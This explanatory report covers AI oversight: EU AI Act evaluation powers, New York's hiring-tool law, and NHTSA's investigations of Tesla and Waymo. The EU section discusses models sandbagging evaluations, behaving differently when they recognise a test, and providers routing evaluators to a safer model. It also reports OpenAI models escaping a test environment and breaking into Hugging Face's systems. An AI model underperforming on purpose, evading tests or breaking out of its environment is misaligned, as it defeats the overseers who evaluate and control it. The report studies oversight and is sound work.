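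National authorities can act on a dangerous system before 2027. The Act's preamble states that they may take measures on any AI system that presents a risk, including the majority that face no specific requirements. Until the high-risk rules apply, however, the Act gives an authority few detailed standards to hold a company to, and the company could more easily dispute the authority's findings in court.

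### Evaluating general-purpose models

For general-purpose models, Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. If these are insufficient to judge whether the provider complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 93, it can then require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses access can be fined (European Commission, *Article 92*), and fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

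These evaluations take place after release, but they may still examine only the model. To learn how a chatbot affects its users, the AI Office would have to use its separate powers over AI systems.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets detailed rules for model evaluations, which took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission must specify what access it wants and by when. It can ask for access to the model's weights, its source code, and the servers that run it, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. Its access may include everything the provider's own employees can access. The provider must not impose limits that seriously impede the evaluation.

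This is much more access than evaluators usually get. When METR, an independent testing organisation, evaluated OpenAI's o3, it could not see the model's internal reasoning. METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning that o3 could have underperformed on purpose without METR noticing. Uuk (2026) cites this evaluation in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

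The Commission can also require a provider to switch off any logging that would track the Commission's access to a model, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. If the Commission tests a model through an ordinary connection to the provider's servers, the provider can record every question. It could then add a filter for those questions, or send the Commission's traffic to a more cautious version of the model while the public continues to use the original. This would resemble Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Uuk supported the power to switch off logging because of this risk.

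Switching off the logs hides the questions from the provider, but the provider still knows an evaluation is taking place because it has received a formal decision about it. A dishonest company could therefore prepare a special version of the model in advance. The Commission could check for this by putting the same questions to the public product from ordinary accounts and seeing whether the answers differ more than chance would explain. It could also obtain the weights and run the model on its own computers, where the provider could not change it during the evaluation, but it would still have to verify that the public product used the same weights.

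Neither method helps if the model recognises that it is being tested. Access to its internal workings might help, because evaluators could look for signs of recognition that do not appear in its answers. However, the methods for doing this are still imperfect.

Switching off logs also has drawbacks. Providers use logs to detect misuse and theft, and the Commission's testers may have unusually deep access. Without logs, the provider will also lack its own record if the two sides later disagree about what the model did. The rules require outside experts to maintain appropriate security protocols, and the testers would need careful records to defend their findings.

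In comments on the draft rules, Uuk asked for an explicit right to test versions of a model without safeguards. The final rules do not mention such versions, though employee-level access could include them. Uuk also wanted the Commission to publish summaries of its findings and to be able to take emergency measures at any stage. The final rules allow emergency measures, including keeping a model off the market, before formal proceedings begin. It is less clear what emergency measures the Commission could take once proceedings are under way.

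### The first months of enforcement

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission's powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported, and went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

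Over the summer there was a series of AI incidents. In one, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 11 September a European Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that before then the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

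By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

All of these answers come from the companies. An open letter described in the same newsletter urged the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare about, for instance, their computing power and test results. Its signatories also wanted the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

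### What American authorities can demand

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its authorities mostly apply older laws on consumer protection and product safety to AI.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, has two main ways to compel information. One is Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it order companies to answer written questions for a study, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. It used this power in 2025 to question seven companies about companion chatbots. Such studies often cover fewer than ten companies because a federal paperwork law requires extra approval to send identical questions to ten or more.

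When the FTC suspects a violation, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena and can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony. A company can ask the FTC to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it.

Most state attorneys general have similar powers: they can issue subpoenas or civil investigative demands under their state's consumer-protection law before deciding whether to sue. Several have done so in inquiries into chatbots. Investigators can learn from internal emails what a company knew about a problem and when, which they could not learn by testing the product. But these inquiries are usually confidential until they end in a lawsuit or settlement, so other authorities and researchers may wait years for the evidence.

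Federal vehicle-safety law allows the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to demand information from manufacturers. Since June 2021, it has used this power to require ongoing crash reports from named makers and operators of automated vehicles under a standing order. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under some conditions, and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human supervises. A company must report any serious enough crash if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

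NHTSA loosened the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash if it would qualify only because a vehicle needed towing. For automated driving systems, a minor crash that causes only property damage must be reported if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. A fall in reports after that date might therefore reflect the new thresholds rather than safer vehicles.

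The American order has one clear advantage over Article 73 of the AI Act, which is that the company doesn't have to decide whether its system caused the crash. It reports that the system was on and that a crash happened, and the authority can then investigate the cause. A comparable rule for the hospital tool would require a report whenever a patient had a serious drug reaction after a consultation in which the tool wrote the notes. The authority would have many more reports to sort through, most of them about reactions unrelated to the tool, but it would depend less on the firm's judgment.

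| What the authority gets | EU AI Act | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Documents** | From providers, on request or by formal decision | FTC and state demands, with courts to enforce them |
| **Data** | Development data for high-risk systems; logs once the postponed rules apply | Whatever a valid demand covers |
| **Live access** | To general-purpose models, and to systems that the AI Office supervises | No general right written for AI |
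| **Incident reports** | Now for the most capable models; later for high-risk systems | Crashes of automated vehicles, under NHTSA's order |
| **Testimony** | Staff explanations during inspections | Sworn testimony |
| **Orders** | Correction, withdrawal or recall | FTC settlements and court orders; vehicle recalls |

### New York's hiring law in practice

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how little a law can achieve when the responsible agency doesn't look hard enough for violations. The law covers automated tools that employers use to screen candidates for a job or promotion, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. According to DCWP's summary, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use such a tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received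 notice. The audits compare how a tool treats people of different races and sexes. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require companies to carry out and publish bias audits of commercial products.

Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law began in July 2023. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of the first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's compliance checks.

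The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's summary. Stronger legal powers are unlikely to explain the difference, because the auditors were examining the department and had no special powers over private employers. They seem to have checked more carefully. However, their findings were only potential breaches, and 32 companies are too few to show how common violations are across the city.

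The department also relied on complaints, and it received only two in the two years. That is very weak evidence of how many employers broke the law, because an applicant who gets a rejection email usually can't tell whether software or a person made the decision. The law addresses this by requiring employers to notify candidates, but an employer that ignores the law may not send the notice, and its applicants then have no reason to complain. People who did want to complain could have trouble reaching the right office. When the auditors made 12 test calls to the city, staff directed only three correctly.

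Even a determined agency would have found the law hard to enforce. In *Null Compliance*, student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the others were probably breaking the law. Others may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that theirs fell outside the law, which covers only tools that replace human judgment or substantially assist it. Employers largely make that decision themselves, and an outsider who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell which explanation applies. To find out, the department would have to ask employers which tools they use and how recruiters use the scores.

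New York City has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The vendor predicts more investigations and real penalties in 2026, but vendors of compliance software have an interest in saying so.

### Staff and shared expertise

Brussels has far stronger powers than New York's department, but its resources are also modest. Stan reported at the end of July 2026 that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people. If that unit had handled the August requests alone, it would have had at most one or two people for each company. McNeil (2026) reported in the Associated Press story *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that the AI Office was also adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The office had opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which may be a cheap way to learn what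 to investigate.

Eight think tanks want the Commission to have 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Until then, according to the same article, the Commission will probably act mostly on complaints instead of checking companies systematically. New York's experience suggests that relying on complaints would miss many problems, especially where people don't know that a system has judged them. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) also reported criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

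The amended Act requires the EU to give the AI Office "adequate resources", but it leaves the amount to the normal budget process. The Office can recover the cost of its work from a company that has broken the rules, but it has to pay for the investigation first and gets nothing back if the company complied.

Member states were supposed to name their national authorities and a single contact point for market surveillance by 2 August 2025. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of a contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). More may have done so since. The delay matters most for products like the hospital and benefits tools, which the AI Office does not supervise.

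It would be wasteful for each of 27 countries to hire its own team of language-model specialists, and there may not be enough specialists to do so. The Act allows authorities to share them in several ways. National authorities can run joint investigations with each other and with the Commission, and can consult a scientific panel of independent experts, possibly for a fee. The AI Office can appoint outside experts and auditors, borrow investigative teams from national authorities that agree to lend them, and ask a national authority to carry out an inspection on its behalf.

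A national authority that can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. The Office has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. An authority that had traced the missing "not" in the hospital tool to the licensed model could use this route if the tool counted as high-risk. If a national authority suspects a company that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the Office to step in, but the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

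Many people who can evaluate advanced models work for the companies that make them, or did so recently. The European Commission must consider an expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and experts must declare their interests. Uuk notes that the EU's medicines agency looks back three years for employment in the industry, and its food-safety agency asks for five years of declared interests. Uuk nevertheless proposed letting people move straight from AI companies into evaluation work until August 2028, with stricter limits on past ties after that and a 12-month ban on returning to a provider. The ban is meant to remove the incentive to write a lenient report about a future employer.

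## How do investigators find a defect from incident reports?

A single incident report rarely identifies a defect. If a Tesla using its driver-assistance system hits a parked fire engine, the software may have missed the fire engine, the driver may have been looking at a phone, or another car may have pushed the Tesla off course. Investigators therefore look for a pattern across many crashes, and then for something in the product that explains it. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, investigated Tesla's Autopilot this way between August 2021 and April 2024.

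Autopilot combines cruise control that slows for the vehicle in front with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It is a Level 2 system, the industry's term for driver assistance that a human must supervise.

### The trigger

NHTSA opened the case because Teslas had crashed at 11 scenes where first responders were in or beside the road. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021), these crashes injured 17 people and killed one. The case initially covered an estimated 765,000 cars.

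Eleven crashes among 765,000 cars are weak evidence of how often Autopilot fails, but all eleven happened at emergency scenes. These scenes usually have flashing lights, cones or flares, so a driver watching the road has a good chance of noticing one. Repeated crashes there suggested that some drivers weren't watching and that the software wasn't making up for it.

NHTSA started with a preliminary evaluation. In June 2022, after finding six more crashes, it moved to an engineering analysis (EA22002). The agency had to take this step before it could seek a recall (Shepardson, 2022, *U.S. agency upgrades Tesla Autopilot safety probe, step before possible recall*, Reuters).

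### Letters to Tesla and its competitors

In September 2021 NHTSA also asked 12 other carmakers, including Ford, Toyota and BMW, for information for what it called a "comparative analysis", according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Probe Leads NHTSA to Request Documents From 12 Carmakers*. It asked how many vehicles with Level 2 systems they had sold or leased, how many miles those vehicles had driven with the systems on, and what the latest updates had changed, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *NHTSA seeking driver-assist data from other automakers in Autopilot probe*.

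NHTSA also asked Tesla and its competitors how their systems kept drivers engaged and detected emergency scenes, what the companies told customers, and how they decided whether a system had played a part in a crash. Outsiders can't fully repeat the comparison because some of the answers are confidential. Toyota (2021), for example, sent a partial response and asked NHTSA to keep parts of it secret.

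During the investigation, in late September 2021, Tesla sent some cars a software update to improve their detection of emergency lights in the dark. In a letter on 12 October, NHTSA (2021) asked about the update and reminded Tesla of its legal duty to start a recall when it finds a safety defect.

### Sorting 956 crashes

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes two batches. For 446 crashes between January 2018 and August 2022, investigators used video from the cars' cameras, data logs, and event data recorders, which store details such as speed and braking around the time of a crash.

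The other 510 came from reports that Tesla had to file under NHTSA's standing order on crashes, up to the end of August 2023. For these, the investigators relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some. When they had neither, they used Tesla's list of the material it held to decide how confident to be in their assessment.

| What happened | Earlier batch | Later batch | Total | Fatal crashes |
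|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla struck something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip, for instance on a wet road | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off Autosteer, apparently by accident | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
| Car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving | 15 | 60 | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 83 | 82 | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information | 66 | 65 | 131 | 4 |
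| Autopilot was not fully on, or the crash was unrelated | 31 | 50 | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 0 | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| **Total** | **446** | **510** | **956** | **29** |

The top three rows contain the 467 crashes that NHTSA considered relevant. It set aside the other 489, including 16 of the 29 fatal crashes. The number of alleged Autopilot crashes was therefore about twice the number that investigators counted after checking them.

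Only 12 of the 467 crashes appear in complaints that owners sent to NHTSA, according to the agency's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed the case. Reports under the standing order or in the media include 421 of them, and Tesla's own submissions include 259, with some overlap.

Frontal crashes made up 32% of the earlier batch and 13% of the later one. The standing order began only in June 2021, so NHTSA must have learned of many of the earlier crashes in other ways. That alone may have changed the mix of crashes, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that Autopilot improved.

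The accidental switch-offs show how a design can confuse a driver. If the driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer stopped but the cruise control kept running. The car then held its speed with nobody steering and drifted out of its lane. In 43 of the 55 such crashes in the earlier batch, the driver had overridden the steering less than five seconds before the crash.

### How long the driver had

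The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people. To find out whether the drivers could have avoided the crashes, investigators worked out how long before impact an attentive driver would first have seen the hazard. They had enough data to do this for 109 of the 143 frontal crashes in the earlier batch.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
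| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In 59 of the 109 crashes with usable timing (54%), the hazard was visible to the driver for at least five seconds. A car at 65 miles an hour travels about 145 metres in that time. Including the 34 crashes without usable timing could change the percentage, but not enough to remove the pattern. The share would range from 41%, if the hazard was visible for less than five seconds in all 34, to 65%, if it was visible for at least that long in all of them.

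The investigators also checked what drivers did before 135 of the crashes. In 82% of these, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and in 78%, the driver steered that late or not at all. One driver in Virginia hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across the road, and another in North Carolina hit a child who had just got off a school bus. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the tractor-trailer, and could have avoided hitting the child or reduced the harm.

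These percentages lack a control group. Drivers without Autopilot also hit things they should have seen, and many of them brake late. The sample also leaves out cases where Autopilot users noticed a hazard and took over in time. So NHTSA could show from the crashes that the drivers weren't paying attention, but it needed evidence about Autopilot's design to show that the system had made them less attentive.

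### Driving the cars and comparing them

NHTSA's staff tried the Teslas and competing cars themselves. They compared how much control each system took, where it would operate, how well it detected hazards, how it kept the driver engaged, how easy it was to switch on, and what the company called it.

One difference was how the systems responded when the driver steered. If a Tesla driver tried to adjust the car's path, for example to leave more room beside a lorry, Autopilot resisted. If the driver pushed through the resistance, Autosteer switched off and the driver had to switch it back on. The other systems let the driver steer, then resumed lane-keeping automatically. NHTSA thought Autopilot's design could discourage people from taking part in the driving.

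NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control. Competitors tended to use words such as "assist" or "team". The agency called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that took a lot of control and would operate in many places.

When no rule specifies exactly how attentive a driver must be, an authority can use similar products as a standard. The competitors' cars were evidence that a company could sell a driver-supervised system with stronger safeguards than Tesla's, even if, as Tesla could have argued, some people will always misuse such a system. But NHTSA was mainly comparing designs, and it did not establish in its published findings that drivers of the other cars crashed less often.

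### Why the finding covers the driver and the software together

A Level 2 system can miss some hazards and still work as designed, because the driver is expected to catch them. If a closed-track test had shown that Autopilot didn't stop for a parked fire engine, Tesla could have replied that stopping was the driver's job. A separate test of the driver-monitoring system could have found that its warnings appeared when Tesla intended, yet the two systems could still fail together. NHTSA found that drivers had crashed even though they met Tesla's criteria for staying engaged.

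An update can improve the software and still lead to more crashes if drivers come to trust it too much. Suppose the software misses a stopped vehicle once every 100,000 miles and drivers catch 99.9% of these misses. The car then hits a stopped vehicle once every 100 million miles. If an update halves the misses to one every 200,000 miles, but drivers now catch only 99% of them, the car crashes once every 20 million miles, five times as often as before. A test of the software alone would show that misses had halved, but would not detect the increase in crashes.

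A study of drivers before release could miss this change because most participants would be new to the system, as in a two-week trial of the hospital tool. The drivers would also know that someone was watching them.

NHTSA took its findings to Tesla in the last quarter of 2023. On 12 December Tesla filed a recall of all its cars with Autopilot, about 2 million. In the filing, Tesla accepted that the system's controls "may be insufficient" to prevent driver misuse in some circumstances, and promised better warnings. NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened another into whether the recall had worked.

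### Numerator, exposure and under-reporting

To find out whether cars crash more or less often with Autopilot on, an investigator would divide the number of crashes by the miles driven. But the number of crashes counted depends on how the company learns of them.

Tesla learns of many crashes through telemetry, the data its cars send over the mobile network. This works only if the car has a signal and the crash hasn't broken its antenna. For the most part, Tesla also receives crash data only when an airbag or a similar device, such as a seat-belt tensioner, has fired. According to NHTSA, an airbag fires in only 18% of crashes in police records, and its investigators found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's telemetry had missed.

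Suppose a fleet drives a billion miles and has 1,000 crashes that the police record, or one every million miles. If the company counts only the 18% in which an airbag deploys, it gets 180 crashes, or one every 5.6 million miles. The fleet then looks more than five times as safe as ordinary drivers who crash equally often but whose crashes are counted from police statistics. The distortion for Tesla may be smaller, because seat-belt tensioners can fire without an airbag deploying and the company also learns of crashes in other ways.

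The same telemetry can make Tesla look worse in comparisons with other carmakers. Most of those that NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers to report crashes. If a competitor's fleet also drove a billion miles and had 1,000 crashes, but customers reported only 60, the competitor would appear to have a third as many crashes as the fleet with telemetry.

In general, the rate an investigator observes is:

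observed rate = c × N / E

Here N is the true number of crashes, E is the exposure, and c is the share of crashes that reach the records. If c differs between two fleets, the ratio of their observed crash rates is off by a factor equal to the ratio of their c values. In the airbag example, c is 0.18 for the fleet and 1 for the police statistics, so the fleet's crash rate would appear 82% lower even if the true rates were equal.

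For these reasons, NHTSA examined the details of individual crashes instead of relying on what it called "a simplistic crash rate comparison" between Tesla and its competitors. It gave weight to how long the hazard was visible, whether the driver could have avoided the crash, and what the car and driver did. NHTSA could use this evidence to describe a dangerous pattern without knowing about every crash, but it could not reliably estimate how common the pattern was.

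The public crash reports can't supply the missing rate either, because the standing order doesn't require companies to report mileage. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an early-warning mechanism that wasn't designed for comparing companies. NHTSA believes that requiring mileage would change the order's purpose and add to companies' work, and it can request mileage once it opens an investigation. To limit under-reporting, the order requires a company to report a qualifying crash however it learns of it, including from a news story or a lawsuit, without waiting for its telemetry to confirm the crash.

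Tesla accounts for roughly 85% of all Level 2 crash reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026). Lambert, who is critical of Tesla, believes that its cars also drive more miles with Level 2 systems than any other company's, so the 85% is not evidence of a worse product.

Lambert found that Tesla blacks out the crash description in virtually all its public reports, as confidential business information, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota black out almost none. NHTSA can read the full reports, but outsiders have to reconstruct the crashes by matching the place and time to local news. Journalists had identified three more fatal crashes this way by November 2026 (Hill and Parkinson, 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*).

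### Tesla's own figures

Tesla publishes very favourable crash rates. Most of the recent argument concerns Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system that also steers on city streets. In February 2026 Tesla reported 830 major collisions over about 4.4 billion FSD miles in the United States and Canada, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. That is one every 5.3 million miles. Tesla's figure for the average American driver is one every 660,000 miles, Electrek reported. By these figures, driving with FSD would be about eight times as safe.

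The dispute over this claim is about whether the two numbers measure the same thing. Chance is a smaller problem, because with 830 collisions, random variation would move the FSD figure by only about 7% either way.

Tesla built the American average from police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. It considers these the closest match in severity to its own major collisions, most of which set off airbags or similar devices. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal objected in a letter released in June (Senator Markey's office, 2026) that many crashes that require towing are milder, and that Tesla could have used federal figures on airbag deployments. Drawing on a Reuters investigation, they added that the average American car is much older than the average Tesla and lacks many safety features.

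Tesla acknowledges that its method has limits, one of which may make it look worse in the comparison. It cites an estimate that drivers don't report to the police 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes with only property damage. If some comparable crashes go unreported, the average driver crashes more often than the American figure suggests.

Tesla argues more convincingly for comparing its cars with FSD on to its cars under manual control. Both groups are Teslas and report crashes in the same way. If the same share of crashes is missing from each group, c cancels out in the formula above. Tesla calls this the "most direct and statistically valid comparison" and says it clearly favours FSD.

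Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* examines Tesla's figures from November 2025. On highways, FSD had one major collision every 8.9 million miles, compared with one every 1.5 million for the average American driver and one every 5 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features such as automatic braking. FSD therefore looks 5.9 times as safe as the average driver, but only 1.8 times as safe as a manually driven Tesla with those features.

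Even the second comparison may favour FSD, because drivers choose when to use it. If they take over in heavy traffic, or if the system disengages when sun glare affects its cameras, the harder miles count as manual driving. Tesla separates highways from other roads, but this corrects only part of the bias.

Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, reports that cars with FSD had 99% fewer minor collisions during highway lane changes than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. This comparison is fairer than a broader one because it covers the same manoeuvre on the same type of road, but drivers may still make the most difficult lane changes themselves.

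Another disagreement concerns crashes just after FSD switches off. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it, which Tesla says allows for the time drivers need to recognise a hazard and take control. NHTSA's standing order uses 30 seconds. Koopman argues that a surprised driver can need much longer than five seconds, so Tesla's count leaves out some crashes that FSD contributed to. But a car on a highway can travel half a mile in 30 seconds, so the longer window will also include some crashes unrelated to FSD.

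Koopman also notes that Tesla's automatic reports can miss the worst crashes, because those crashes can destroy the equipment that sends the reports. He concludes that a fair comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than manual driving. This seems right. Tesla's figures are compatible with a real benefit, but outsiders can't distinguish it from the effects of easier driving conditions and unreported crashes.

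A product with a favourable average safety record can still have a defect. A system could prevent many crashes caused by tired drivers and still drive into stopped vehicles that an attentive person would have avoided. Under American law, those collisions can justify a recall regardless of how many crashes the system prevents.

### Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

In October 2024 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) of FSD after four reported crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. Since mid-2021 Tesla had been moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It had added software meant to detect when the cameras' view is degraded and warn the driver.

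By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, Tesla's FSD software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before impact, according to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). NHTSA found more crashes of this kind in Tesla's responses, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

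Nine crashes are far fewer than the 467 in the Autopilot case, but they point to a specific fault. A developer could look for this fault before release by driving into low sun or artificial fog and recording when the warning appears. It is harder to test whether the warning comes early enough, because that depends on what the driver is doing.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the warning software the next day. When NHTSA finished the preliminary evaluation, almost two years later, it still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

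The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told the agency that limits in how it stored and labelled its data had prevented it from consistently identifying all the relevant crashes. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Tesla might have data on a crash but not report it to the investigators because nobody had labelled it as a crash in fog.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. NHTSA estimated that the analysis covered 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, and planned to examine six more recent incidents.

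### The July 2026 request

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It asked for video, logs and warning times from every crash in poor visibility in which FSD was on at any time in the 15 seconds before the crash. It also asked for Tesla's own tests, including any from before Tesla switched to using only cameras. Test results from before release may therefore become evidence in an investigation of the released product.

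Some of NHTSA's questions concern a trade-off in the warning software. If Tesla makes the software quicker to flag poor camera visibility, it will catch more real problems but also produce more false alarms and needless braking. NHTSA asked for the number of correct detections, false alarms and misses, and for any changes Tesla had made to reduce false braking. It also asked why Tesla changed a warning from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024.

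NHTSA also asked what Tesla knew. It wanted emails and test records related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considered relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

As in the Autopilot case, the agency also wanted to know what drivers believed. It listed 15 public statements by Tesla or its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asked whether each was accurate. One was that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Another accompanied a video of a driver making espresso while the car drove itself. In 2025 Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, had already raised concerns with Tesla about a feature that could encourage drowsy drivers to turn FSD on.

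NHTSA also requested Tesla's mileage for each month since July 2024, broken down by vehicle model and by whether FSD, Autopilot, cruise control or the driver was in control. The public crash reports lack this exposure data. With it, the agency could calculate its own crash rates instead of relying on Tesla's.

But total mileage is a poor measure of exposure for a fault that appears only in poor visibility. Suppose FSD has ten such crashes in a billion miles, or one every 100 million. If only 1% of those miles involved glare, fog or dust, the rate in those conditions would be one every million miles. NHTSA did not ask Tesla to break down the mileage by visibility, so the agency would have to estimate that share another way, perhaps from weather records.

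Tesla had until 12 August to answer or risk fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million. It asked for six more weeks on eight of the questions, including those about the individual crashes, its tests and "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for those answers to 23 September but left the mileage deadline unchanged. In early December 2026 the investigation was still open, and NHTSA had not announced a recall.

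## How can an authority tell whether a fix has worked?

A company can install a software fix on thousands of cars within days, but an authority may need months to find out whether the failures have stopped. NHTSA has had this difficulty with Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses since 2025, and they continued to do so after the company updated every car.

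Drivers in Texas must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and swings out its stop arm, a sign on the side of the bus, because children may be about to cross the road.

### From the Atlanta video to the recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. It paused, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, near children who were getting off. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that a local television station aired a video that month. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October because of the media coverage. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists this one incident and no crashes. But Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already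 happened.

Waymo's engineers found a cause the same month. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars are designed to stop for school buses but also to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include buses. After a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, the software could wrongly determine that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and make the car drive on to clear the way. Waymo installed a fix gradually between 5 and 17 November.

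The school district in Austin, Texas, had been collecting videos from cameras on its buses. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, reported 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one of them, a Waymo car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school.

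Four days later an NHTSA official asked the company whether it would stop driving at those times, whether it had a suitable fix, and whether it planned a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused to suspend service but announced a recall on 5 December, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. All 3,067 recalled vehicles had received the update by 17 November, so the recall put the fix on the public record without changing the cars.

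By then the fix was in doubt. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* reported another violation on 1 December. Early that month the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park, where the company tested two cars for four hours. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). The known fault involved a mistaken judgment about surrounding traffic, which may be hard to reproduce in a car park.

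By mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24 violations. Education Week (2026) reported that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own inquiry on 23 January. The NTSB investigates accidents and recommends safety improvements but can't order a recall.

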